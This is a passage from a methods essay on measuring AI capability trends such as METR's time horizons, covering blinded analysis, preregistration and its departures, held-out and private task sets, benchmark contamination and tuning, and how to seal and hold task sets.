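This changes the slope of a fitted straight line by exactly k. Suppose horizons really double every 4 months, which is 0.25 doublings a month, and k is −0.08. The analysts would see 0.17 doublings a month, or a doubling time of 5.9 months, and would not know whether the true pace was faster or slower. They could still judge whether a straight line fits, because the change does not affect how much the trend bends. Other people would have to choose the success curve, because anyone who had seen the unaltered horizons could work out k.

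Information about the models would still leak. An analyst could guess that the letter with the most successes was the newest model. The scaffold is another clue, since a group is likely to run Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex. An analyst could easily identify older models by matching their results, task by task, to the raw data METR publishes. The staff who set up a new model also know which one it is, and a small organization may not have enough other people to make all these decisions.

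MacCoun and Perlmutter recognize a similar technical problem in blinding the data while keeping the features the analysis needs. They also mention that researchers may not be motivated to use a method that makes desirable results harder to get. They think future research should test how well blinding and preregistration work.

UBC's *Blind Analyses*, a physicist's slides, adds that analysts commit in advance to publishing the result they get when they lift the blind. Blinding does not guarantee a correct analysis, and analysts may still fix mistakes.

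### When the frozen code is wrong

METR's own series shows why a plan needs a rule for mistakes. The method METR describes chooses each model's horizon h and slope β to maximize the log-likelihood, which measures how well the curve fits the passes and failures. Until March 3, 2026, the program actually maximized

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10

The extra term penalizes steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, but there are few longer tasks to constrain the rest of its curve. With a slope of 1, its 50% horizon is 4 hours. If the penalty reduces the slope to 0.9 and the curve still passes through 80% at one hour, the horizon rises to 4.7 hours. For a weak model that solves 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change in slope reduces the horizon from 15 minutes to 13.

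Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less, so the error had made progress look faster. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. Horizons doubled about 7.6 times between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so an error of that size in the last model's horizon would shorten the estimated doubling time by only about 4%. The effect would be larger in a one-year study. If horizons really doubled three times during the year, the same error in the last model's horizon would shorten the estimated doubling time from 4.0 months to 3.6, measured from the first model to the last.

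If METR had frozen this program, the error would have stayed in every estimate it produced. Tests on simulated data might have revealed the problem beforehand, but tests can miss errors. The group therefore needs a way to correct errors that doesn't also let it change any result it dislikes.

The first safeguard is to publish the frozen and corrected figures side by side. METR did something similar when it published every model's horizon with the old penalty and with the fix. The corrected figure can be the main result if the code clearly contradicts the written plan. The penalized fit would contradict a plan that specified a maximum-likelihood fit, but not one that specified only "logistic regression", because a penalized fit is also logistic regression. Researchers can test for a clear contradiction by asking someone who has seen the plan and the code, but none of the results, whether they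 agree that there is an error.

*A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* reports a similar problem in a preregistered, blinded psychology study. After lifting the blind, the researchers found a typo in how their code labeled stimulus types. They reported and corrected it, and still regarded the analysis as confirmatory because there was only one sensible correction. One of them had earlier departed from the plan to resolve an inconsistency in it, while the results were still hidden.

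The second safeguard is a dated amendment for every change. METR's public log records the March correction in a single line. A full amendment would also describe the effect on each result, what prompted the check, and whether staff had already seen the results. Scheduling code reviews in advance would help keep staff from checking only the results that surprise them.

The amendment should include the exact change to the code. METR's corrected program still contains the penalty, so someone who compared only the formulas would see no difference, but C is now 100,000, which makes the penalty too weak to matter.

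The third safeguard is a new version number whenever the estimand changes, as METR used when it changed its task suite in January 2026.

| Type of change | Example | What the group should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Code contradicts the plan | Removing an unplanned penalty | Both figures, with the corrected one as the main result |
| Staff find a better method | One slope for all models | The frozen result as the main one and the new method as exploratory; an amendment for models not yet tested |
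| The estimand changes | New kinds of tasks | A new version number, with some models measured under both versions |

### How often researchers depart from their plans

Research in medicine and psychology shows that departures from the plan are common and that authors often fail to mention them. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, comparing the outcomes in each article with those in the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors declared the change.

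Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 undeclared new outcomes, or 5.4 per trial. The 87% is high partly because one missing secondary outcome was enough to count as a discrepancy. More seriously, the articles on 13 trials omitted at least one planned primary outcome.

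Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none of the 31 letters they received. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The team had found that this comparison took one to seven hours per trial. For one trial, two registries and a protocol from the same period listed three different sets of planned outcomes.

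Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, did a similar check in psychology. They collected the 38 plans from all 23 articles that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They could not properly assess 11 of the plans, because four did not make clear which document was the final plan and seven lacked basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis.

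Of the 27 studies Claesen and colleagues could assess, two had no departures from their plans and one disclosed all of its departures. The other 24 had at least one departure that the article did not fully disclose. Undisclosed departures were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies). The true numbers may be higher, because Claesen and colleagues counted a study as following its plan when the plan was too vague to tell. Researchers in one study, for example, had registered a list of possible predictors without saying exactly which model they would fit.

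Many departures were harmless, and disclosing one can take a single sentence. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited one extra by mistake, and reported it. Neither project shows how many of the departures changed a study's conclusions. The psychology articles also came from the first few years of preregistration, so practice may have improved since then.

A group measuring AI trends could make departures from its plan much easier to check by registering its code. A reader could then list every difference between the registered and final programs in seconds, although understanding what the differences do would take longer.

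### A retracted paper about preregistration

Even experts on preregistration can misreport what they registered. In 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues on the replicability of 16 effects (Jessica, 2023, *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*). The paper reported an 86% replication rate and credited practices such as large samples and preregistration (*More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research*, 2023). Protzko's coauthors included Brian Nosek, executive director of the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, who had helped introduce the term "researcher degrees of freedom".

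In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024), Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer report that the project's public files show a different original plan, which was to test whether effects shrink simply because scientists study them. The data did not support this idea. The published paper moved most of those results to the supplement and focused on replicability, using measures and analyses that the team had not preregistered, although the paper claimed otherwise.

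The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In the *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), the editors also object that the reporting was incomplete and that people who knew the data chose the outcomes and analyses. All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration, but disputed the editors' other concerns.

In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024) describes reviewing the case for the journal. The team claimed in the paper that it had also preregistered its pilot studies, but Jessica found registrations for only a handful. Jessica also found that terms such as "original discoveries" sometimes referred to effects from the pilots and sometimes to those from the later confirmatory studies.

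A group measuring AI capabilities could make a similar mistake by registering exactly how it will test each model, but choosing the time window and trend line after seeing the horizons. The headline doubling time would then not follow a plan, even though every individual measurement did. In the Protzko case, critics used dated public files to find the original plan, which shows the value of keeping such files public.

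### An AI study that lists its departures

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor devote a section to their departures from the registered plan. They audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated how far the tested models were behind the best available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

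Their list includes departures that do not flatter the study:

- They replaced the AI model they had registered for extracting information, partly because the new one cost about 7% as much per token.
- They left two planned variables out of a statistical model because their dataset did not contain them.
- They did not report several planned analyses, including one that would have shown how the results varied across many combinations of choices.
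- They missed a rule that should have stopped the work. Two people had to agree on each paper's main model with a score of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their check gave 0.896, but the score was actually 0.681.

Freezing the code for that agreement check, after testing it against the written rule, might have prevented the last problem.

For some departures, Gringras and Salahshoor also show how much the result could change. They had planned to have an independent person settle disagreements between the two human coders, but instead used a language model directed by one of the coders. Their main estimate is that 52.5% of abstracts make claims about AI in general rather than particular models. The estimate would be 50.2% using one coder's labels alone and 58.6% using the other's. Reporting these figures is more informative than a general assurance that the departure did not matter.

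Readers have to request the full dataset and the separate register that lists the smaller departures from the plan. Gringras and Salahshoor state that they registered the study before posting the manuscript, but readers need to know whether they registered it before seeing the data.

### A checklist for readers

A reader comparing a registration with a published AI trend can go through these steps:

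1. Find the final registration. It should be public, permanent, read-only and dated by a third party. Look for competing versions and other registrations by the same group.
2. Compare its date with the first test of any model in the analysis, not with the publication date.
3. Check that the registration covers the headline claim as well as the individual measurements.
4. Recompute the hash, run the code on the published results, and see whether it gives the published number.
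5. Apply the eligible-model rule yourself and list any missing models. Do the same for tasks that the group dropped or repaired.
6. Compare the success rate, time window, curve, and treatment of cheating and refusals with the plan.
7. Look for every registered analysis in the report, and check that the group labels any new ones as exploratory.
8. For each departure, look for a date, a reason, a statement of whether the group had seen the results, and the figure with and without the change.

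## What held-out tasks protect against

A group can follow its plan exactly and still overstate progress if a new model was trained on the tasks. Held-out tasks reduce this risk, but how much depends on whether the group hides them from the public, from AI developers or from its own staff.

### Three dangers

Contamination happens when a model's training data include the test tasks or their solutions. Developers train on huge collections of internet text, so it can happen by accident. To prevent it, a group has to keep its tasks and solutions out of anything a developer might train on, including code repositories, forum posts and logs of earlier tests.

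Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing the tasks. They can train it on similar problems, or submit many versions and release the one that scores best. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR publishes a description of every task in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of its longer tasks. In 2025 the leading models' time horizons were between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Many HCAST tasks of about that length are cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems, and a developer could easily commission more like them. The post adds that developers have other reasons to train on such problems, so they may tune to METR's test without meaning to.

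Training a model on tasks similar to the held-out ones makes it better at them. If a model were trained on cybersecurity contests, its time horizon on those contests would still be correct, but it would be a poor guide to the model's ability at software work in general. To prevent this tuning completely, evaluators would have to hide the topics and scores as well as the tasks, and then readers could not tell what the horizon measures.

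The group measuring the trend can also distort it by choosing tasks or analyses after seeing which models pass. Hiding the tasks from developers doesn't prevent this. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each solves half of 100 hidden candidate tasks, with no connection between which ones they solve. The group wants a harder suite, so it tests A first and keeps only the 50 tasks that A failed. A scores 0% on these tasks and B scores about 50%. If A was released before B, the trend shows a large jump between two equally good models.

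| Danger | What to hide | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Tasks and solutions | The public and AI developers |
| Tuning to the test | Tasks, detailed topics and repeated scores | AI developers |
| Choices made after seeing results | Which models pass which tasks | Staff who choose the tasks and analysis |

### How repeated use wears out a hidden set

Developers can learn a little about hidden tasks from every score reported to them. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a test with 100 hidden tasks, and each version has a true success rate of 50%. Each score then has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 59% on average, but only 50% on new tasks. With 400 hidden tasks, the highest-scoring version would score about 55% on average.

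Overfitting can be worse when people use earlier results to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They simulated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. Every example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, because each check of an attribute had revealed something about that set and the classifier combined this information.

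Dwork and colleagues' solution, the reusable holdout, lets analysts use the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. Analysts work freely on the training set and then ask the program, for example, how accurate a classifier is. If its accuracy on the two sets is similar (within about 4 percentage points in the simulation), the program returns the training figure, so the analysts learn only that the two are close. If the figures differ by more, the program returns the holdout figure with some random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. In the simulation, this prevented the overfitting.

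METR probably has too few tasks to use this method. Its January suite has 228, but a standard bound requires about 330 to estimate the success rates of 20 versions all to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, even if the versions were chosen before anyone saw a result. A group with a small suite can still limit how many scores it gives each developer, round those scores, and publish how many versions it tested. It should also count how often it uses the hidden tasks itself. When METR's staff try several success curves or time windows on the same results, they also make the hidden set a weaker check.

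### Older evidence from rebuilt tests

Researchers can look for overfitting by building a new test that closely matches an old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image classification tests that researchers had used for almost a decade. They repeated the original procedures for collecting and labeling images to build new tests of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test.

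They divided the drop into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the effect of tuning models to the old test, and the distribution gap is the effect of the new images being harder or easier. The tests were large enough to rule out chance as the main cause of the drop in accuracy. The better models lost less accuracy, and the ranking hardly changed. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had had longer to tune them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, despite their careful efforts to match the originals.

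A small difference in difficulty can also change a trend. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

An improvement from 90% to 98% on the old test corresponds to an improvement from about 79% to 93% on the new one, so progress looks faster on the new test even though nobody had cheated on the old one.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found clearer signs of contamination. They wrote GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 problems matched to GSM8k, a popular public test of school mathematics. People shown five problems picked out the one from GSM1k only 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 problems from the new set and 4.1 from the old. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k's release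 also did about equally well on both sets.

Many later models, including almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families, did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think this is most likely because these models could solve new problems of this difficulty even if they had seen the old ones. This would not necessarily hold for tasks at the limit of a model's ability, which determine its horizon.

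### Tuning to a test whose questions keep changing

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard for language models where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The public submits new questions every day, so memorizing old ones should help less than on a fixed test. But developers can still tune their models to the kind of question that users ask and the kind of answer they like.

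*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that the Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the Llama 4 release.

To measure the benefit of choosing the best of several submissions, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to a leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, so a developer can gain places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

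Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising that data's share of one training stage from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Singh and several colleagues disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Their experiments are good evidence that tuning is possible, but the team could not see the scores of other developers' private versions, so it could not measure how much those developers gained.

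### ARC-AGI's separate sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI and keeps several sets of tasks at different levels of secrecy. The current size of each ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set is 120 tasks, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). The rules for access come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*:

| Set | Who can see the tasks |
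|---|---|
| Public | Anyone |
| Semi-private | Model providers' servers during testing, under agreements not to retain the data |
| Private | A small number of trusted parties |

The Foundation acknowledges that semi-private tasks may leak over time. METR's private tasks are also semi-private by this standard, because METR has to send them to computers it does not control, although it requires providers not to retain the data.

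*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that only 13 of 66 papers reported scores on both public and private tasks. The private scores were 10–20% lower. Some of this drop may not be due to overfitting, because the ARC Prize Foundation considers the public tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI easier than the semi-private ones.

The sets in ARC-AGI-2 are much closer in difficulty. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports that one system scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. If both sets were random samples of 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.6 points, so the 3.2-point gap could easily be chance. The agreement not to retain data, which was meant to protect the tasks, also lowered the system's accuracy on the semi-private set, making the two scores harder to compare.

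A small gap does not prove that a test is sound either. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC color codes (3 for green and 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. They infer that its training included a lot of ARC data, but cannot tell how much this helped.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how training on puzzles similar to the public tasks could raise scores on hidden tasks too. A developer could have a model write millions of these puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. If the public and private tasks are alike, both scores rise and the gap between them stays small. Comparing public and private scores can therefore reveal memorization of published tasks but miss this kind of tuning.

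The Foundation recommends making private tasks different from public ones. This better tests whether a model can handle new kinds of problems, but the private score then measures performance on a different population of tasks. A group estimating a trend would have to keep the task population the same from year to year, or the quantity it estimates would change.

### METR's private and public tasks

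In 2025 an outside contributor reanalyzed METR's original data using only the tasks labeled fully private. The first attempt, described in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, moved the forecast for month-long tasks from before 2030 to 2039. But it had also removed all the very short tasks, and with them every model before GPT-4. After METR staff pointed this out, the contributor restored the short tasks, and the forecast became mid-2030. METR ran its own version of the check, which also kept the RE-Bench tasks (machine learning research problems), and found a doubling time of roughly eight months, compared with about seven in the original paper. Apart from the very short tasks, only 32 of the 170 tasks were fully private, so the error bars were much wider.

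Alexander Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR repeated the comparison on version 1.1 of the suite. Both the problem and the solution were public for 34 of the 228 tasks (15%): one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Each public listing includes a request that developers not train on the task.

Without these tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, some up and some down. The 80% horizons generally changed more, and many recent models did somewhat worse. The exception at 50% was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry compared it with Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that the older model did not always solve:

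| Public task | Success rate, Opus 4.5 | Success rate, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: nanogpt_chat_rl | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: rust_codecontests_inference | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small_scaling_law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: fix_embedding | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic_regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: which_does_worse | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 already solved the fifth RE-Bench task every time. Barry attributes the fall in Opus 4.6's horizon almost entirely to the RE-Bench tasks.

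There are good reasons to doubt that contamination explains this pattern. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench material. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, require a model to optimize something, such as a program's speed.

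A large change in horizon can also come from a modest change in success rate. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 is shallow, with a slope of about 0.6. If the slope stays the same, cutting the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes lowers the predicted success rate on a 12-hour task only from 50% to 42%. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so removing five that the model nearly always solves could easily have this effect. Barry thinks the drop probably just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

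METR's comparison cannot separate what Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, because the private tasks are not matched copies of the public ones. Removing RE-Bench removes published tasks, but also long tasks and optimization problems. A better test, modeled on GSM1k, would give Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 new private problems like those in RE-Bench. If Opus 4.6 kept its lead, memorization of the public tasks would be an unlikely explanation.

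Even that test would not rule out tuning. Anthropic's statement covers only the public tasks, so a developer could truthfully make the same statement after training on many similar optimization problems.

Some tasks that remained in METR's private set may also have had solutions online. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions, although it is unclear how many of those tasks METR used. This figure probably differs from Barry's count because the two define "public" differently. A task adapted from an existing contest may have a solution online even if METR never published its own version.

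The choice between the two horizons also affects the trend. If GPT-4's horizon stays the same, using 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 lengthens the doubling time since March 2023 from 4.6 months to about 5.1, calculated from those two models alone. In a one-year study with three true doublings, the same 40% drop in the last model's horizon would lengthen the doubling time from 4.0 months to 5.3.

Barry considers using only private tasks a reasonable approach, and METR's usual practice of including all of them is reasonable too. A group that chose between them after seeing these results could move the headline in either direction without leaking or altering a single task. A registered plan could avoid this with a rule such as:

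> The main result will use only tasks for which the group has found neither the problem nor the solution in public. The group will also report the result for all tasks. If any model's horizons on these two sets of tasks differ by more than 25%, the group will write at least ten private tasks that match the public ones in length and type, and test that model and its predecessor on them.

Under this rule, the main result would have been 7 hours 11 minutes or a figure based on even fewer tasks, and the 40% difference would have triggered the follow-up test. The number of new tasks and the 25% threshold are only examples. METR would need to choose the actual values before testing the next model, considering that a main result based on fewer tasks usually has a wider interval.

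## Building, sealing and replacing a task set

To avoid choosing tasks after seeing results, a group can finish each task set before testing any of the models the set will measure. It then has to keep the tasks secret, prove that it hasn't changed them, and link each set to the previous one.

### From a task population to dated sets

The group starts with the task population in its analysis plan and writes a rule for which tasks to include. Thomas Kwa of METR acknowledges that the distribution behind METR's suite is not very well defined, so reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends. For example, all of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration. If the group added collaborative tasks to its suite halfway through a series, it would be measuring something new.

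Random sampling leaves the least room for choosing tasks selectively. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested language models on a random sample of mathematical conjectures rather than on hand-picked successes. A group measuring software skills could list every job that engineers at ten partner companies finished in one quarter, draw 300 at random, and keep those that meet written conditions, such as having a result that a program can score.

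The conditions should not depend on whether current models fail. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one to two years, and that this could introduce selection bias. First Proof, which tests AI on mathematics problems that researchers have solved but not published, also screens its problems with current models. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes preparing about 20 questions, which the organizers checked to see whether a frontier model could already solve or nearly solve them. Screening makes sense for a single test, because easy problems waste the referees' time, but in a trend it would exaggerate the difference between the models used for screening and their successors.

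The group should make more tasks than it needs, since some will turn out to be faulty. METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks (9%), so a reserve of 10% is a reasonable minimum, and the group would need a larger one to replace leaked tasks as well.

The group should collect human times for every task before dividing the pool, so that all the sets share the same timing conventions. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* identifies two problems to avoid. METR mostly stopped human attempts at eight hours and averaged only the successful ones. Under those rules, a task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 100 hours gets about the same recorded time as one that takes 1 to 10 hours, because only the fast attempts count. METR also had the contributor recruit a tester for their own task, and paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says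 both were honest, but METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Independent testers and a much higher time limit would help. Assigning testers to tasks at random would also remove a bias that ErnestScribbler could not check for, in which stronger people get the harder tasks.

Suppose the group needs three sets of 60 tasks. It sorts its tasks by length, keeps related tasks together, and shuffles them so that each set has a similar mix. If staff controlled the shuffle, they could put the tasks they expect to be easiest in the last set. To rule this out, they can publish hashes of all the tasks and name a future lottery draw, then seed the shuffle with the winning numbers.

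### What a sealed task proves

The group can hash tasks in the same way as analysis code. For each task, it hashes a file that contains the instructions, the scoring program, the human times and a salt, which is a long random string that prevents guessing. If the group hashed a human time by itself, anyone could find it by hashing all 60,000 whole numbers of minutes up to 1,000 hours and looking for the match. On the opening date, the group releases the files, and readers recompute the hashes.

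Hashing each task separately lets the group open one set without exposing the others. The group can still register a single short string by hashing the ordered list of hashes. *Verifiable official statistics*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a similar system in which a statistics publisher records one combined hash on a public ledger. Anyone with the data file can recompute the hash and verify who published the file.

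A matching hash shows that a file has not changed, but not that its contents are correct. *A Proof of the Third and Cubic Borwein Conjectures* (2026) gives this warning about its own list of hashes, which "identifies the exact supplied files" without certifying the mathematical reasoning. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows how many faults a private set can contain. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Hashes of the faulty versions would still have matched. The plan therefore needs a rule for faults that staff find after sealing, and the group should publish both versions of any task it repairs.

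A hash also can't prove secrecy, because it stays the same however many people have read the task. Nor does it show that the sealed set was the only one, because a group could privately try a model on several sets and register the most convenient. Requiring groups to register the total number of tasks they made, including rejected ones, would at least force a dishonest group to make a false statement. The lottery shuffle prevents staff from choosing among the tasks in the registered pool, but it can't reveal tests they ran before publishing the hashes. Detecting those would require an outside custodian or the AI developers' usage records.

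### Who holds the tasks

The simplest arrangement is for the group to keep its own tasks. Staff can then repair faults quickly, but the people who choose the analysis may be able to read the tasks. Secrecy also depends on everyone who helped write them. HCAST gives each task one of four privacy levels, from "fully private" to "easy to memorize". The contributor's task is labeled fully private, but METR would have had no reliable way to know if the contributor had posted a solution.

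A group can publish an encrypted file and release the key later. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) did this for the first batch of problems in *First Proof*. In early February they published ten questions with encrypted answers, which they planned to release on February 13. Anyone could try the questions in the meantime.

This protected the answers but gave the organizers no control over how people ran the test. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI says that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment, and acknowledges that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

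Unlike a hash, encryption lets an outsider with the key open the task files on the planned date, even if the group dislikes its results and refuses to release them. Splitting the key so that any three of five people can open the files together makes it harder for one person to leak the tasks or block their release. Encryption can't protect tasks during a test, though, because the model has to read them.

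An outside body can control how systems are tested as well as the tasks. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project ran every system itself. It started a new cloud computer for each one, copied over the team's code and the ten problems, let the system run for up to 24 hours, and shut the computer down. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names so that referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. The mathematicians who supplied problems also had to register in advance a statement about each proof's novelty, strategy and difficulty. If a model then solved a problem, the mathematician who supplied it could not start calling it easy without contradicting that statement.

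A custodian also needs to be independent of the developers whose models it tests, as the dispute over FrontierMath shows. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can see all of them and the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it.

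In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement not to use the material for training. This did not satisfy the economist Paul Romer, who complained in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that one Epoch official had suggested the holdout already existed while another said the team was still working on it. He wanted OpenAI's model tested on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, which this holdout could not provide.

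Withholding the solutions stops a model from memorizing them, but a developer could still pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, or train on similar ones. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either, but readers can't check whether anyone kept a verbal promise. A trend group should therefore publish its agreements along with its plan, and state who owns the tasks, who has seen them, and who can block publication.

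| Custody | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The measuring group | Cheap, and staff can repair faults quickly | Staff who choose the analysis may see the tasks |
| An outside body | Can also run the tests and hide the models' names | May depend on AI developers for money or access |
| Encryption with an outside key holder | The group cannot refuse to open the set | No protection once testing starts |

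### Testing closed models exposes the tasks

Testing a closed model requires sending the tasks to servers run by its developer or the developer's cloud providers. In a software task, the testers can keep the scoring program and reference solution on their own computer. The server still receives the instructions, every file the model opens, and the model's work, including a correct solution if the attempt succeeds. Web searches can also leak parts of a task to search companies. Three of the five systems in First Proof's third batch ran with web search on, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

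Data-retention terms limit what a model provider may keep. When Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues tested questions for the first batch, they turned off data sharing for training. As they understood the terms, Google would still keep the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. They also understood that OpenAI could keep chats longer once it had separated them from the user's identity, and that Google could keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them.

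For the second batch, the project screened problems only under zero-data-retention terms, which forbid the provider from storing the prompts and answers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on those terms, so the organizers left it out of the screening. A trend group with the same policy might be unable to measure the strongest model. Outsiders also can't verify that a provider has deleted anything. The terms help mainly by making it a breach of contract to keep the tasks for training.

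First Proof could accept some exposure in the main test because it used each batch of problems only once and published them soon afterwards. A trend group can do the same by waiting to test several models together. If it opens a set in July and tests every eligible model released from January to June, each model was finished before its developer received any of the tasks. The results arrive up to six months late, though, and a developer may withdraw a model before it is tested. If the group tests each model on release, only the first model from each developer is tested on tasks its developer has not already received.

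Open-weight models avoid the problem because anyone can download and run them. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that the team behind Humanize, one of the third-batch systems, self-hosted the open-weight model Kimi K3.

### Tasks whose answers do not exist yet

One way to keep answers from leaking is to choose tasks whose answers don't exist yet. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has used this idea since 1994 to test methods that predict the shapes of proteins. Every two years, laboratories give the organizers the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures they are about to determine, or have determined but not released. Teams submit predictions before the structures become public, and assessors score them without knowing who made them. Difficulty varies between rounds because the targets depend on what laboratories are studying. The organizers estimate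 difficulty from each target's similarity to proteins with known structures, so the estimate doesn't depend on how well the new predictions did.

Competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad use new problems each year, and give models and people the same test. Only a small group sees the answers beforehand. Forecasting questions can't leak their answers, since even the people who write them don't know the outcome. But they measure only forecasting, and the group running the test has to fix in advance how it will decide each answer. Unsolved conjectures have no solution to leak either, but a failure is hard to interpret because the conjecture may be false or far too hard for anyone to prove. They also have no human completion time, so they can't be used to calculate a time horizon.

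A group measuring time horizons could instead use work that people are about to do. When an engineer at a partner company starts a job, the group would give the same job to the models and record how long the engineer takes. No solution exists when the models run, and the human time is measured on real work. The group would still need a scoring method that doesn't just reward similarity to the engineer's solution.

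### How long the tasks need to be

A set also has to be hard enough for the strongest model it will meet. Rearranging the formula for the wait until a target horizon gives the task length needed after m months, if the leading horizon is now h and doubles every D months:

h × 2^(m / D)

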